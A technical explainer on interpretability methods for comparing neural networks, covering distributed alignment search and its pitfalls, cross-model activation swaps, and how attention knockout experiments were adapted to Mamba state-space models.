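The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by a group around Atticus Geiger and Zhengxuan Wu. It searches for a part of an activation vector that behaves like one variable of a high-level model. That part need not be a set of neurons, and often can't be. For example, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, on a counting task and found two neurons whose activity closely followed the count. Copying both neurons' activity from one run into another produced the correct output for the copied count in only 39.9% of tests.

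DAS gets around this by rotating the vector before swapping anything. Suppose two neurons jointly store a count as their sum and something unrelated as their difference. In the base run they have the values (5, 1), so the sum is 6 and the difference 4. In the source run they have the values (4, 6), with sum 10 and difference −2. To transfer the count alone, a researcher needs a vector with sum 10 and difference 4, which is (7, 3). Copying either neuron, or both, would not produce it. In general the patched vector is

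$$\hat h = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $Q$ is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles) and $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The formula rotates both vectors, takes $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back. Finding $Q$ works as follows.

1. The researcher picks a high-level model, one of its variables, an intervention site in the network, and a size $k$.
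2. For a base and a source input, the high-level model runs on the base with the variable set to its source value. Its output becomes the label.
3. The network runs on the base with $\hat h$ patched in. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to make the label more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
4. The score is the IIA on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

Step 3 rewards any rotation that produces the correct output, whether or not the network ever uses the directions that the rotation picks out.

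### Patches that work through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their toy network copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. Normally, all the information passes through the third value. They call the first value disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

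We now patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that weights the first two values equally. The hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Along that direction they differ only because of the first value, which is disconnected from the output, but the patch splits the difference between the first two values, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch gives the correct output for every pair of inputs, even though it doesn't change the third value, which is the one the network uses.

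Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside MLPs. An MLP's second matrix maps a long vector to a much shorter one, so many directions in its input don't affect its output. In GPT-2, Makelov's team found a direction that seemed to encode the order of two names, but it was in a layer that earlier researchers had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, and they found a direction there for the same information that passed further tests.

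The same arithmetic applies to Mamba. Its output projection $W_o$ halves the number of channels, so at least half of the dimensions just before it are disconnected in this sense. Searching there carries the same risk as searching inside a transformer's MLP.

Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the kind ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway in a matrix that never stored the fact. Successful editing alone doesn't identify which matrix in Mamba corresponds to the one ROME edits in a transformer.

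Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the proposed test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the portion of a direction that has no effect on the next matrix's output and checks whether the rest has a similar effect. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is the third value alone. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output, because the output weights let a rise in the third value cancel a fall in the second. With that part removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

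Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The directions found in its MLPs had an IIA of only 0% to 4.2%, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues would treat such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the gap between the two names' scores, which can shift considerably before the model's answer changes.

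So the test is unreliable, and the GPT-2 example is weaker than it first looked, but the dormant route is still not part of the toy network's normal computation. That may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output. But a comparison of architectures is usually about what each network does without intervention, and for that purpose a match that depends on a value that is always 0 is a false match.

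### Running counts and recomputed counts

A correspondence map can only find a variable that the network has. Grant, Goodman and McClelland's counting task shows that two architectures can perform equally well but differ in which variables they have. Each sequence contains 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce one response token per item and stop. The researchers trained LSTMs and GRUs (both older recurrent networks) and two-layer transformers to over 99% accuracy, then tested three candidate programs.

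- *Up-Down* keeps one running count, which rises with each item and falls with each response. It also records which phase the sequence is in.
- *Up-Up* counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.
- *Context-Distributed* keeps no running count. At each step it looks back over the sequence, gives every item +1 and every response −1, and adds them up.

In recurrent networks trained with distinct item and response tokens, DAS found the running count of Up-Down, which fitted better than the two counts of Up-Up. To test the transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the latest token, after the first layer, with the vector from another sequence. If that vector held a running count, the model should have continued from the new count, but in 96.4% of tests it continued from the original one. Some of these transformers could have relied on a token's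 position instead of counting, so the team trained others on sequences with meaningless filler tokens mixed in. The replacement didn't change what these models did in 94.9% of tests.

The transformers recomputed the count at every step. Interventions on the value each token contributes to the sum, which is the variable in Context-Distributed, had an IIA of 0.800 in the original transformers and 0.935 in those trained with filler tokens. The lower IIA is consistent with the original transformers relying partly on position.

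There is also an argument that a two-layer transformer has no alternative, because it has too few layers to keep a long running count. A transformer layer at one position can read only what the layer below wrote at earlier positions. If each count has to be built from the previous one, one layer can count as far as the first item and two layers as far as the second, so a running count over 20 items would need about 20 layers. The argument doesn't rule out running counts in large transformers, which have many more layers, or in models that write out intermediate steps, which can store a count in their own text.

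Whether a network stores a running count determines what the counterpart of an intervention can be. In a GRU, a researcher can add 2 to the running count by editing the recurrent state once, and every later step inherits the change. The small transformers store no count for later steps to read, so that edit has no counterpart in them relative to Up-Down. The researcher can instead change what individual tokens contribute, which makes later positions compute a different total. Grant and colleagues did something close to this in a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified task. They added an extra token's contribution to the attention sum, and the stopping point moved as predicted every time. The two edits can count as the same only relative to a coarser model that has the tokens' contributions and their total but no running count.

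### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

One version of the counting task used the same token for items and responses. On GRUs trained this way, rotations gave low scores for both Up-Down and Up-Up. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the vector as well as rotate it. Scores rose above 95% for the variables of both Up-Down and Up-Up.

The two programs are different algorithms, but their variables are linearly related. After five items and two responses, Up-Up stores 5 and 2, while Up-Down stores their difference, 3. A general linear map can define one variable in terms of others, whereas a rotation has to keep variables at right angles. Even with a general linear map, another program reached only 72.2% on GRUs trained with distinct tokens and 89.4% on those trained with a shared one.

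With no restriction on the map, those limits disappear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can then count as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
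- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm its own;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation vector, the vector identifies the input. A sufficiently powerful map can then compute the algorithm's values for that input, make the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. In that case the map implements the algorithm, and the network only has to supply distinguishable vectors.

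Sutter and colleagues found that ordinary training can learn such maps. They tested Pythia language models on the name-completion task described earlier, in which the model must predict who received the drink. The high-level model had a single inner variable, the order in which the names appeared. A nonlinear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models. It also fitted trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task. In a small MLP that had to determine whether two pairs of vectors were either both equal or both unequal, the most complex map scored over 80% before the MLP was trained. With rotations, scores in the trained MLP dropped at the third layer, which seemed to show where the information was easy to reach, but the drop disappeared with a nonlinear map.

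The paper also contains a partial answer. The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. It did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem. Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, since it guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

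Linear maps gave more plausible results. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, their scores rose roughly in line with its accuracy on the task, though they sometimes exceeded it. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. A linear map can also miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

### Swapping activations between models

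The methods so far compare a network with an algorithm. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, compares two networks directly. The method, MAS for short, learns one rotation for each network, so that the first $k$ rotated coordinates mean the same in both. It then takes those coordinates from network $B$ and patches them into network $A$:

$$\hat h_A = Q_A^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_A h_A + D\,Q_B h_B\big)$$

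If the two vectors have different lengths, the method pads or trims the part it transfers. Each rotation may also include an overall scaling. Training uses swaps from $A$ to $B$, from $B$ to $A$, and within each network. The within-network swaps help the search separate what affects behaviour from what doesn't. The reported score is the IIA of the worst direction, so a high score requires a good match both ways.

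An older method, model stitching, learns a single map from $A$'s activations to $B$'s and lets $B$ finish the computation. Stitching is more permissive than MAS or DAS. On GRUs trained on the counting task, it worked almost perfectly with a map that passed only two dimensions, while MAS and DAS needed about four. Grant gives two reasons. Stitching can use directions in $A$ that don't influence $A$'s own behaviour. It also replaces $B$'s whole vector, so it needs to find only one workable vector for each answer and can ignore the rest of the variation in $B$. MAS also scales better to larger comparisons. For ten networks, it learns ten rotations, while stitching every pair in both directions takes 90 maps.

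Two GRUs trained from different random starting points matched well under MAS. A GRU and a two-layer transformer matched well in their input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, but poorly in their hidden states. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the GRU carries a count and the transformer recomputes it. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, two common measures that don't involve interventions, suggested more similarity between the hidden states than the swaps supported. These measures compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network, and those patterns can match even when the networks use the activations differently.

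A low MAS score does not by itself show that an intervention in one network has no counterpart in the other. Grant trained further GRUs to respond with the count modulo 4 or with the count rounded to a multiple of 3. DAS found a single number variable in each, but the variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. MAS requires both networks to encode the same variable in the same way, up to rotation and scale. The criterion based on a shared high-level model is weaker, since each network may have its own map. If one network stores a count on a straight line and another on a curve, "set the count to 7" can still have a counterpart in both. Aligning each network with the algorithm separately is then the more direct test.

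MAS also needs a layer in each network at which to swap, and two architectures rarely have the same number of layers or divide the work among them in the same way. Most earlier work paired layers at the same relative depth, but Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the layer correspondence as well. Their method produces a table of which source layers help to reconstruct each target layer, and a single map between features, shared by all layers. They tested it on 42 pairs drawn from seven language models in three families. Reconstructing activations is a weaker result than reproducing the effect of a swap. However, they also have evidence about effects, because they could transfer steering vectors between models. These vectors change a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

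### Activations that the network never produces

Swapping part of one vector into another may create a vector that the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with every shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. In real language models, they found measurable shifts away from natural activations with three common methods, including a version of DAS.

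Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues built an example with three hidden units, in which any positive activity means "class A". Either the first or the second unit is active on natural inputs from class A, and no unit is active on those from class B. The researchers then added the average difference between the classes to the class B activations, which should change the output from B to A. For one of the two kinds of B input, the output changes as predicted, but only because the intervention activates the third unit, which is silent on every natural input.

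A shift can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives class A as intended when a context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third class, C, which would not occur in that context without the patch. No finite set of test prompts can rule out all such cases.

Grant and colleagues add a second term to the training of the map. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the combination of variable values the patched vector should have. The new term penalises the patched vector's distance from that average. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy at 99.7% or above in both cases. The maps also transferred better to classes outside their training set. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small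 weight on the term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that lower divergence makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

This check matters more for swaps between architectures than for most others. When a transformer's activations go into a recurrent network, we have no general reason to expect that the recurrent network could have produced the result. The basic version of MAS trains only on the outputs, but Grant used the same kind of penalty in a variant for cases where one network, such as a brain, can be recorded but not altered.

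### Many exact matches in one small network

Even an exact match may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search exhaustively. For two candidate algorithms, each a different combination of logic gates, they looked for groups of neurons that matched the gates with an IIA of exactly 1. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

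They also searched in the opposite order, first looking for subnetworks that compute XOR on their own and then for ways to interpret them. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of mappings, perhaps because fewer neurons were left idle, but did not bring it down to one.

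These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should explain why. A trained Mamba-2 model can also contain two disjoint sets of heads with the same effect. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't guarantee a unique one, since many candidates in Méloux and colleagues' experiments were equally simple. One extra neuron is also a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

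They also ask whether uniqueness is necessary. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any mapping that does so is enough. For comparing interventions, the answer depends on whether the mappings differ in where they locate a variable or in which algorithm they use. Suppose the same variable can be found in three places in a transformer and in four places in a Mamba model. That gives twelve pairs of interventions, all of them counterparts relative to the same high-level model. This is harmless unless someone claims to have found the only part of Mamba that does what an attention head does. Non-uniqueness is more serious if two different algorithms fit. An intervention on the transformer may then correspond to changing a variable in either algorithm, and the two translations can lead to different interventions on Mamba.

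### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

One response to this ambiguity is to compare sets of implementations instead of single explanations. Sun and Toneva do this in the test outlined earlier. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

1. Make variants of each network by removing or altering components outside its circuit, the part that earlier interventions found to matter for the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
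2. Run the networks and variants on the same inputs and record their internal activations.
3. Measure how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from another's, in both directions.
4. Check whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and score 1 if so. Do the same for the second network.
5. Repeat for $n$ rounds and add up the scores to get $s$. The result, which they call congruity, is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

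If the two networks are indistinguishable, a network's own variant should be closer in about half the checks. Over 100 rounds there are 200 checks, so $s$ is about 100 and congruity is about 1. If each network's own variant is always closer, $s$ is 200 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They built a transformer for each algorithm and generated 100 implementations from it, with different weights and sizes. Implementations of the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity.

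Their comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia used 200 sentences and ten variants of each model, with models ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Scores were high within each family, averaging 0.73 in one and 0.92 in the other, and low between families, averaging 0.13. The paper does not state which family had the higher average. A score of 0.13 results when a network's own variant is closer in 187 of 200 checks, and a score of 0.92 when it is closer in 108. Although scores between families were generally low, two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with particular GPT-2 models.

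All of these networks are transformers. The theory does not require this, but these experiments do not show how the score behaves between a transformer and a recurrent network. The method also needs a circuit for each network before it can make variants, so any doubt about how to ablate a Mamba layer also makes the result less certain. A high score means only that two networks probably share an algorithm. It does not provide a map between them, so a researcher who wants the counterpart of a particular intervention still has to find it.

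### Restrictions that make a match informative

Before treating a learned match between two networks as evidence, a researcher should limit the kind of map in advance and find out how much that kind of map can achieve on its own. Rotations are a reasonable default. The most useful control is to repeat the search on untrained copies of both networks. Suppose a map between a transformer and a Mamba model scores 90%. If the same search scores 85% on untrained copies, the map is doing nearly all the work. If it scores 20%, most of the result comes from what the networks learned. (These figures are invented.)

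The test inputs should contain names or numbers that were not in the training inputs, because Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences but failed on new names. Rival algorithms should get the same search with the same kind of map, as Up-Up did on the GRUs, because a high score is weak evidence for one algorithm if a rival scores as high.

Swaps should work in both directions, and within each network as well as between them. The patched activations should resemble natural ones with the same variable values, and no unit should be active only under the patch. Without these checks, a match may depend on a pathway that one of the networks never uses. For sites just before a compressing matrix, such as the second matrix of an MLP or Mamba's $W_o$, the search is worth repeating in the residual stream.

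Tight restrictions can miss real matches. For example, a search limited to rotations found little in the GRUs trained with a shared token, although a general linear map could control their counts. A failed match is more convincing when other evidence explains it, as it does for the GRU and the two-layer transformer. Replacing the transformer's hidden state left its behaviour almost unchanged, and two layers are too few to carry a running count.

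## Attention knockout in models that have no attention

Two research teams have adapted attention knockout to Mamba. They chose different substitute interventions and disagreed about whether researchers can block a single pair of tokens in Mamba. Judging between them requires knowing exactly what the original intervention removes.

### What knockout removes in a transformer

An attention layer adds a mask to its scores before softmax. The mask is 0 where one position may attend to another and −∞ where it may not, and softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero. Transformers use this to keep each position from attending to later tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from one position to another by setting more mask entries to −∞ in every head. Because information might still pass between the positions in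 a neighbouring layer, they did this across a window of consecutive layers, 9 of the 48 in GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J.

The experiment used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

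To see what information attention carries to the last position, Geva and colleagues also translated each attention layer's output there into words and checked whether the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, the top word matched the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, but for 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention picks one fact out of many rather than just copying a finished answer.

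Within a single layer, if a mask stops position $q$ from reading position $k$, a researcher can replace the vector at $k$ with anything and the attention output at $q$ stays exactly the same. A substitute for attention knockout in Mamba should have the same property, and we can check whether it does without running a language model.

### The hidden attention matrix

Unrolling Mamba's recurrence, as described earlier, gives a coefficient for every pair of tokens. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, treat these coefficients as attention weights. For one channel, let $u_t$ be the input to the recurrence at token $t$, and write $\bar A_t$ for the decay $e^{\Delta_t A}$ and $\bar B_t$ for $\Delta_t B_t$. The weight of token $k$ in the output at token $q$ is then

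$$\tilde\alpha_{q,k} = C_q^{\top}\Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q}\bar A_i\Big)\bar B_k$$

and the output at $q$ is the sum of $\tilde\alpha_{q,k}\,u_k$ over all tokens up to $q$. The table of these weights is the hidden attention matrix. Ali and colleagues compare $C_q$ to a query and $\bar B_k$ to a key. The product of decays in the middle has no equivalent in ordinary attention. The weights can also be negative, since $B$ and $C$ come from linear projections, so deleting an entry sometimes raises the output.

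Suppose a channel keeps half of its state at every step and has input and output weights of 1. For three tokens the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

With inputs 4, 2 and 1, the third output is $0.25\cdot 4 + 0.5\cdot 2 + 1 = 3$. The recurrence also gives 3, since its state is 4, then $2+2=4$, then $2+1=3$.

Each channel has its own matrix, so a single layer has many. In the small image models that Ali and colleagues compare, a Mamba layer has 384 channels, while a transformer layer has 3 heads. Ali and colleagues used the matrices to draw heatmaps of which parts of an input mattered. They did not delete entries to test the effect.

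### One function, two sets of intervention sites

Mamba-2's matrix has the form of attention without softmax because each head uses a single decay $a_t$ at each token. Dao and Gu show that the matrix then splits into two factors that they multiply entry by entry:

$$M = L \circ (C B^{\top}), \qquad L_{q,k} = a_q\,a_{q-1}\cdots a_{k+1}$$

$C$ supplies the queries, $B$ the keys and the layer's input the values. $B$ here includes the step size that scales each write. The mask $L$ holds products of decays in place of zeros and ones. Dao and Gu call this relation state-space duality. Mamba-1 has a separate decay for every state value, so its matrix is a sum of masked query-key products, one per state value.

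Dao and Gu distinguish between a function and an algorithm that computes it. The recurrence and the matrix are two algorithms for the same function, so their outputs are identical. The recurrence takes time proportional to the length of the text, while the matrix takes time proportional to the square of that length.

The recurrent and matrix forms stop being interchangeable once a researcher intervenes, because each has internal values that the other lacks. If we add a fourth token with input 0 to the example, the fourth output is normally 1.5. In the recurrent form, we can subtract token 1's share, which is 1, from the state at token 3. The third output falls from 3 to 2, and the fourth falls from 1.5 to 1, because this also removes token 1's contribution from all later positions. In the matrix form, we can set the entry in row 3, column 1 to zero. The third output again falls to 2, but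 the fourth stays at 1.5.

Deleting a single entry of the matrix is the closer match to attention knockout, which stops one position from reading a token without affecting the other positions' access to it. A researcher can do the same without building the matrix by running the recurrence normally and subtracting token 1's share from the third output only. The amount to subtract depends on the run, and this intervention is the same operation as zeroing the entry.

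### Other tokens' weights

Deleting a hidden attention entry still differs from masking an edge in a transformer. If the three tokens in the earlier head with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have values of 10, 20 and 30, the head's output is $5 + 6 + 6 = 17$. Masking the first token before softmax increases the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which raises the output to 24. Deleting the first token's term from the finished sum instead lowers the output to 12.

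Zeroing an entry in Mamba always works like the deletion. A researcher who wants matching interventions can change the transformer's instead. Geva and colleagues mention a concurrent study that zeroed a token's value vector, and they describe this as having the same blocking effect. It does block the token, and it leaves the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the arithmetic matches Mamba's. The drawback is that the weights on the remaining values add up to only 0.5. A trained transformer rarely encounters this, while row sums in Mamba vary all the time.

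### Leakage through the convolution

A more serious difference comes from the short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence sees them. Keep the decay of 0.5 and the unit weights, and let the convolution add half of the previous token's value, so that $u_t = v_t + 0.5\,v_{t-1}$. Only the first token carries anything: $v = (4, 0, 0)$. The convolution turns this into $u = (4, 2, 0)$, and the third output is

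$$0.25\cdot 4 + 0.5\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0 = 2$$

The output at token 3 is 2, and all of it comes from token 1. Zeroing the direct entry from token 1 to token 3 removes only 1, because the other half is attributed to token 2. If we raise the first token's value from 4 to 8, the output after the knockout rises from 1 to 2. The substitute therefore lacks the property of a masked edge, since the "blocked" token still controls the output.

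In Mamba-2.8b the convolution covers four tokens, so in "The Eiffel Tower is in", the convolved value at "in" also contains "is", "Tower" and the last piece of "Eiffel". Even if a researcher zeroes every entry from the subject to "in", the entry from "in" to itself still carries part of the subject.

If the convolution were the only step, we could work out the leaked share and subtract it as well, but the SiLU nonlinearity that follows is not additive. Suppose two tokens each contribute 1 to a convolved value of 2. Removing either token lowers the output from SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76 to SiLU(1) ≈ 0.73, a reduction of 1.03. The two reductions add up to 2.06, which is more than the original output of 1.76. The computation therefore does not determine how to divide that output between the tokens.

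In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) tried to make this division anyway, to measure how much each token contributes to each output. Their method applies a function to each token's part of the convolution separately and adds the results, which would be exact if SiLU of a sum equaled the sum of the SiLUs. Of the several approximations they tried, using SiLU itself as the function gave the lowest error. For token 1 in the example above, their decomposition counts both the direct part and the part that arrives through token 2.

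In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, the remaining error grew with depth, averaging 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. Knockout experiments look for the transfer of facts in the middle and last thirds, where the approximation is less accurate. When Pitorro and Treviso removed the nonlinearity and continued training the model, the error fell to zero and the quality of German-to-English translation hardly changed (a score of 83.3, against 83.4 for the original). A researcher who can retrain the model can therefore get an exact decomposition, though of a slightly different network.

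The same paper gives some idea of how misleading the plain hidden attention matrix can be. On translation, the matrix matched words to their translations with error rates between 0.69 and 0.85, while one version of LaTIM had rates between 0.35 and 0.52. Not all of this improvement comes from the convolution, because LaTIM also accounts for the gate and the output projection.

An intervention, though, doesn't require dividing the total into shares. A researcher could run a layer's convolution and recurrence twice, once normally and once with token $k$'s input replaced, and take only the output at position $q$ from the second run. This removes everything that reaches $q$ from token $k$ within that layer's recurrent branch, including what leaked, and leaves other positions unaffected. Neither of the knockout studies described below uses this method.

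### Forgetting that the blocked token caused

A token's step size in Mamba controls forgetting as well as writing, so zeroing the token's entry removes its content but not the forgetting it caused. Suppose token 1 puts 10 into the state, and token 2 has a step size of 3, which keeps about 5% of the state when $A=-1$. Token 1 then contributes 0.5 to the third output (ignoring any decay at token 3). It still contributes 0.5 if we knock out token 2, whereas it would have contributed 9.9 if token 2 had been a filler word with a step size of 0.01. The knockout therefore doesn't remove token 2's largest effect on the output, which was to erase most of token 1's contribution.

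In a transformer, by contrast, a large attention weight on one token lowers the weights on the others, and masking that token before softmax raises them again. The nearest equivalent in Mamba is to set token 2's step size to zero, so that the token neither decays the state nor writes to it. But this removes token 2 for every later position.

### Blocking a token for all later positions

Sharma and colleagues first tried to block the connection between single pairs of tokens. In Mamba-2.8b, a Mamba-1 model, they subtracted one token's direct contribution from the output at another. The model could often still use the supposedly blocked token, both when copying text and when recalling facts. They attributed this to the convolution and abandoned this approach.

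Their substitute acts before the convolution. In windows of 10 layers, they replaced a chosen token's input to the recurrent branch with the average input over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. No information about that token can then reach later positions through the convolution or the state in those layers. They left the token's gate branch, which doesn't move information between tokens, unchanged. They ran this on 700 facts from six relations, such as which city a place is in or which sport an athlete plays.

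Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%, mainly in early-to-middle layers. Blocking the subject did damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to assemble a name from several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48 of 64, where information about the subject apparently moves to later words. Blocking only the subject's last token did the most damage around layers 20 and 21, by which point the model seems to need the complete name.

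Sharma and colleagues concluded that facts flow through Mamba much as they do through GPT models, but they declined to make strong claims about the role of the last position. Their experiment blocks the token for the last position and for all the positions in between. Geva and colleagues blocked only the direct route to the last position, so they could say that information took that route.

### Blocking a single edge

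In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) again cut single edges, by setting individual entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. They compared the results with ordinary knockout in GPT-2. Standard Mamba-2 code never builds the matrix, so they rewrote the layer to build it. They tested 672 facts that all the main models completed correctly, and applied the knockout over windows of 9 layers.

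On a single edge, this is the same operation that Sharma and colleagues had tried and rejected, but the experiments differ. Endy and colleagues blocked all the subject's tokens at once, which closes some of the leaks, because information from "Eiffel" that has spread to "Tower" is blocked too. They also measured a drop in probability, while Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model could still retrieve the token. A partial block can lower the probability without preventing retrieval.

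| Intervention | Positions that lose the token | Leak through the convolution | Weights of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking before softmax (transformer) | The chosen one | No convolution | Grow |
| Zeroing the value (transformer) | The chosen one | No convolution | Unchanged |
| Zeroing a hidden attention entry (Endy and colleagues) | The chosen one | Remains | Unchanged, including any forgetting the token caused |
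| Averaging the token before the convolution (Sharma and colleagues) | All later ones | Blocked | Change, because Mamba-1 recomputes the step size |

In every architecture and size that Endy and colleagues tested, blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last position lowered the probability of the right answer, with the largest drop about 70% of the way through the network. Sharma and colleagues saw their late drop at about the same depth, in layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8b.

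The architectures differed in other respects. GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token of the text, unlike the Mamba models. GPT-2 relied on the relation words in its earliest layers and less so later, whereas the Mamba models relied on them only in later layers. Mamba-1 also depended on the last token's connection to itself, much more than Mamba-2 or GPT-2 did. Llama 3 and Mistral, two other transformer families, behaved like GPT-2 for the first and last tokens, which suggests that those differences come from the architectures and not from one particular model.

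For the relation words, Sharma and colleagues found an effect in the early-to-middle layers of Mamba-2.8b, while Endy and colleagues found one in later layers of the same model. Both results can be right. If the words "is owned by" first combine with one another and the result then moves to the last position, blocking each word for all later positions does damage in early layers, while blocking only what the last position reads does damage in later ones. The prompts also came from different datasets. Either way, we can't say when Mamba uses the relation without specifying which substitute for knockout we mean.

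Window length complicates comparisons across model sizes. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the smallest Mamba models, which have 24 layers, but only 14% of Mamba-2.8b. Knockout impaired the smallest models far more, but with shorter windows they behaved more like the large ones. Endy and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 layers and recommend short ones for small models. Comparisons between architectures likewise need windows that cover a similar share of each network.

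### An intervention that makes the right answer nearly certain

Endy and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that blocking information flow from the last token to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. The probability also rose markedly in Falcon-Mamba. In individual examples they traced the effect to the last layer, but they left its cause to future work.

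One possible cause is the choice of facts. The experiment used only prompts for which the right answer was already the model's top choice, so any change that raises the probability of the top choice will look like better recall. Suppose the right answer scores 1 higher than its only rival. Softmax then gives it a probability of 0.73. Multiplying both scores by 5 raises that probability to 0.99, although the model has learned nothing about the fact. The last layer of Mamba-1 may normally spread probability over several words, in which case removing its contribution would have this effect. Repeating the knockout on facts that the model gets wrong would test this. If the probabilities of the wrong answers also rise to nearly 1, the intervention is sharpening the output and provides little evidence about factual recall.

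### Blocking slow and fast channels separately

Mamba's separate channels allow a finer experiment, called feature knockout by Endy and colleagues, that has no direct transformer equivalent. They ranked the channels in each layer by how slowly their state decays according to the learned weights. They called the slowest third context-dependent and the fastest third context-independent. They then blocked information flow from the subject to the last position in one group at a time.

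Blocking the slow third of the channels had almost the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fast third had little or none. Endy and colleagues suggest that researchers could use decay to find the channels that carry facts, and perhaps prune or fine-tune accordingly. They caution that the analysis is correlational.

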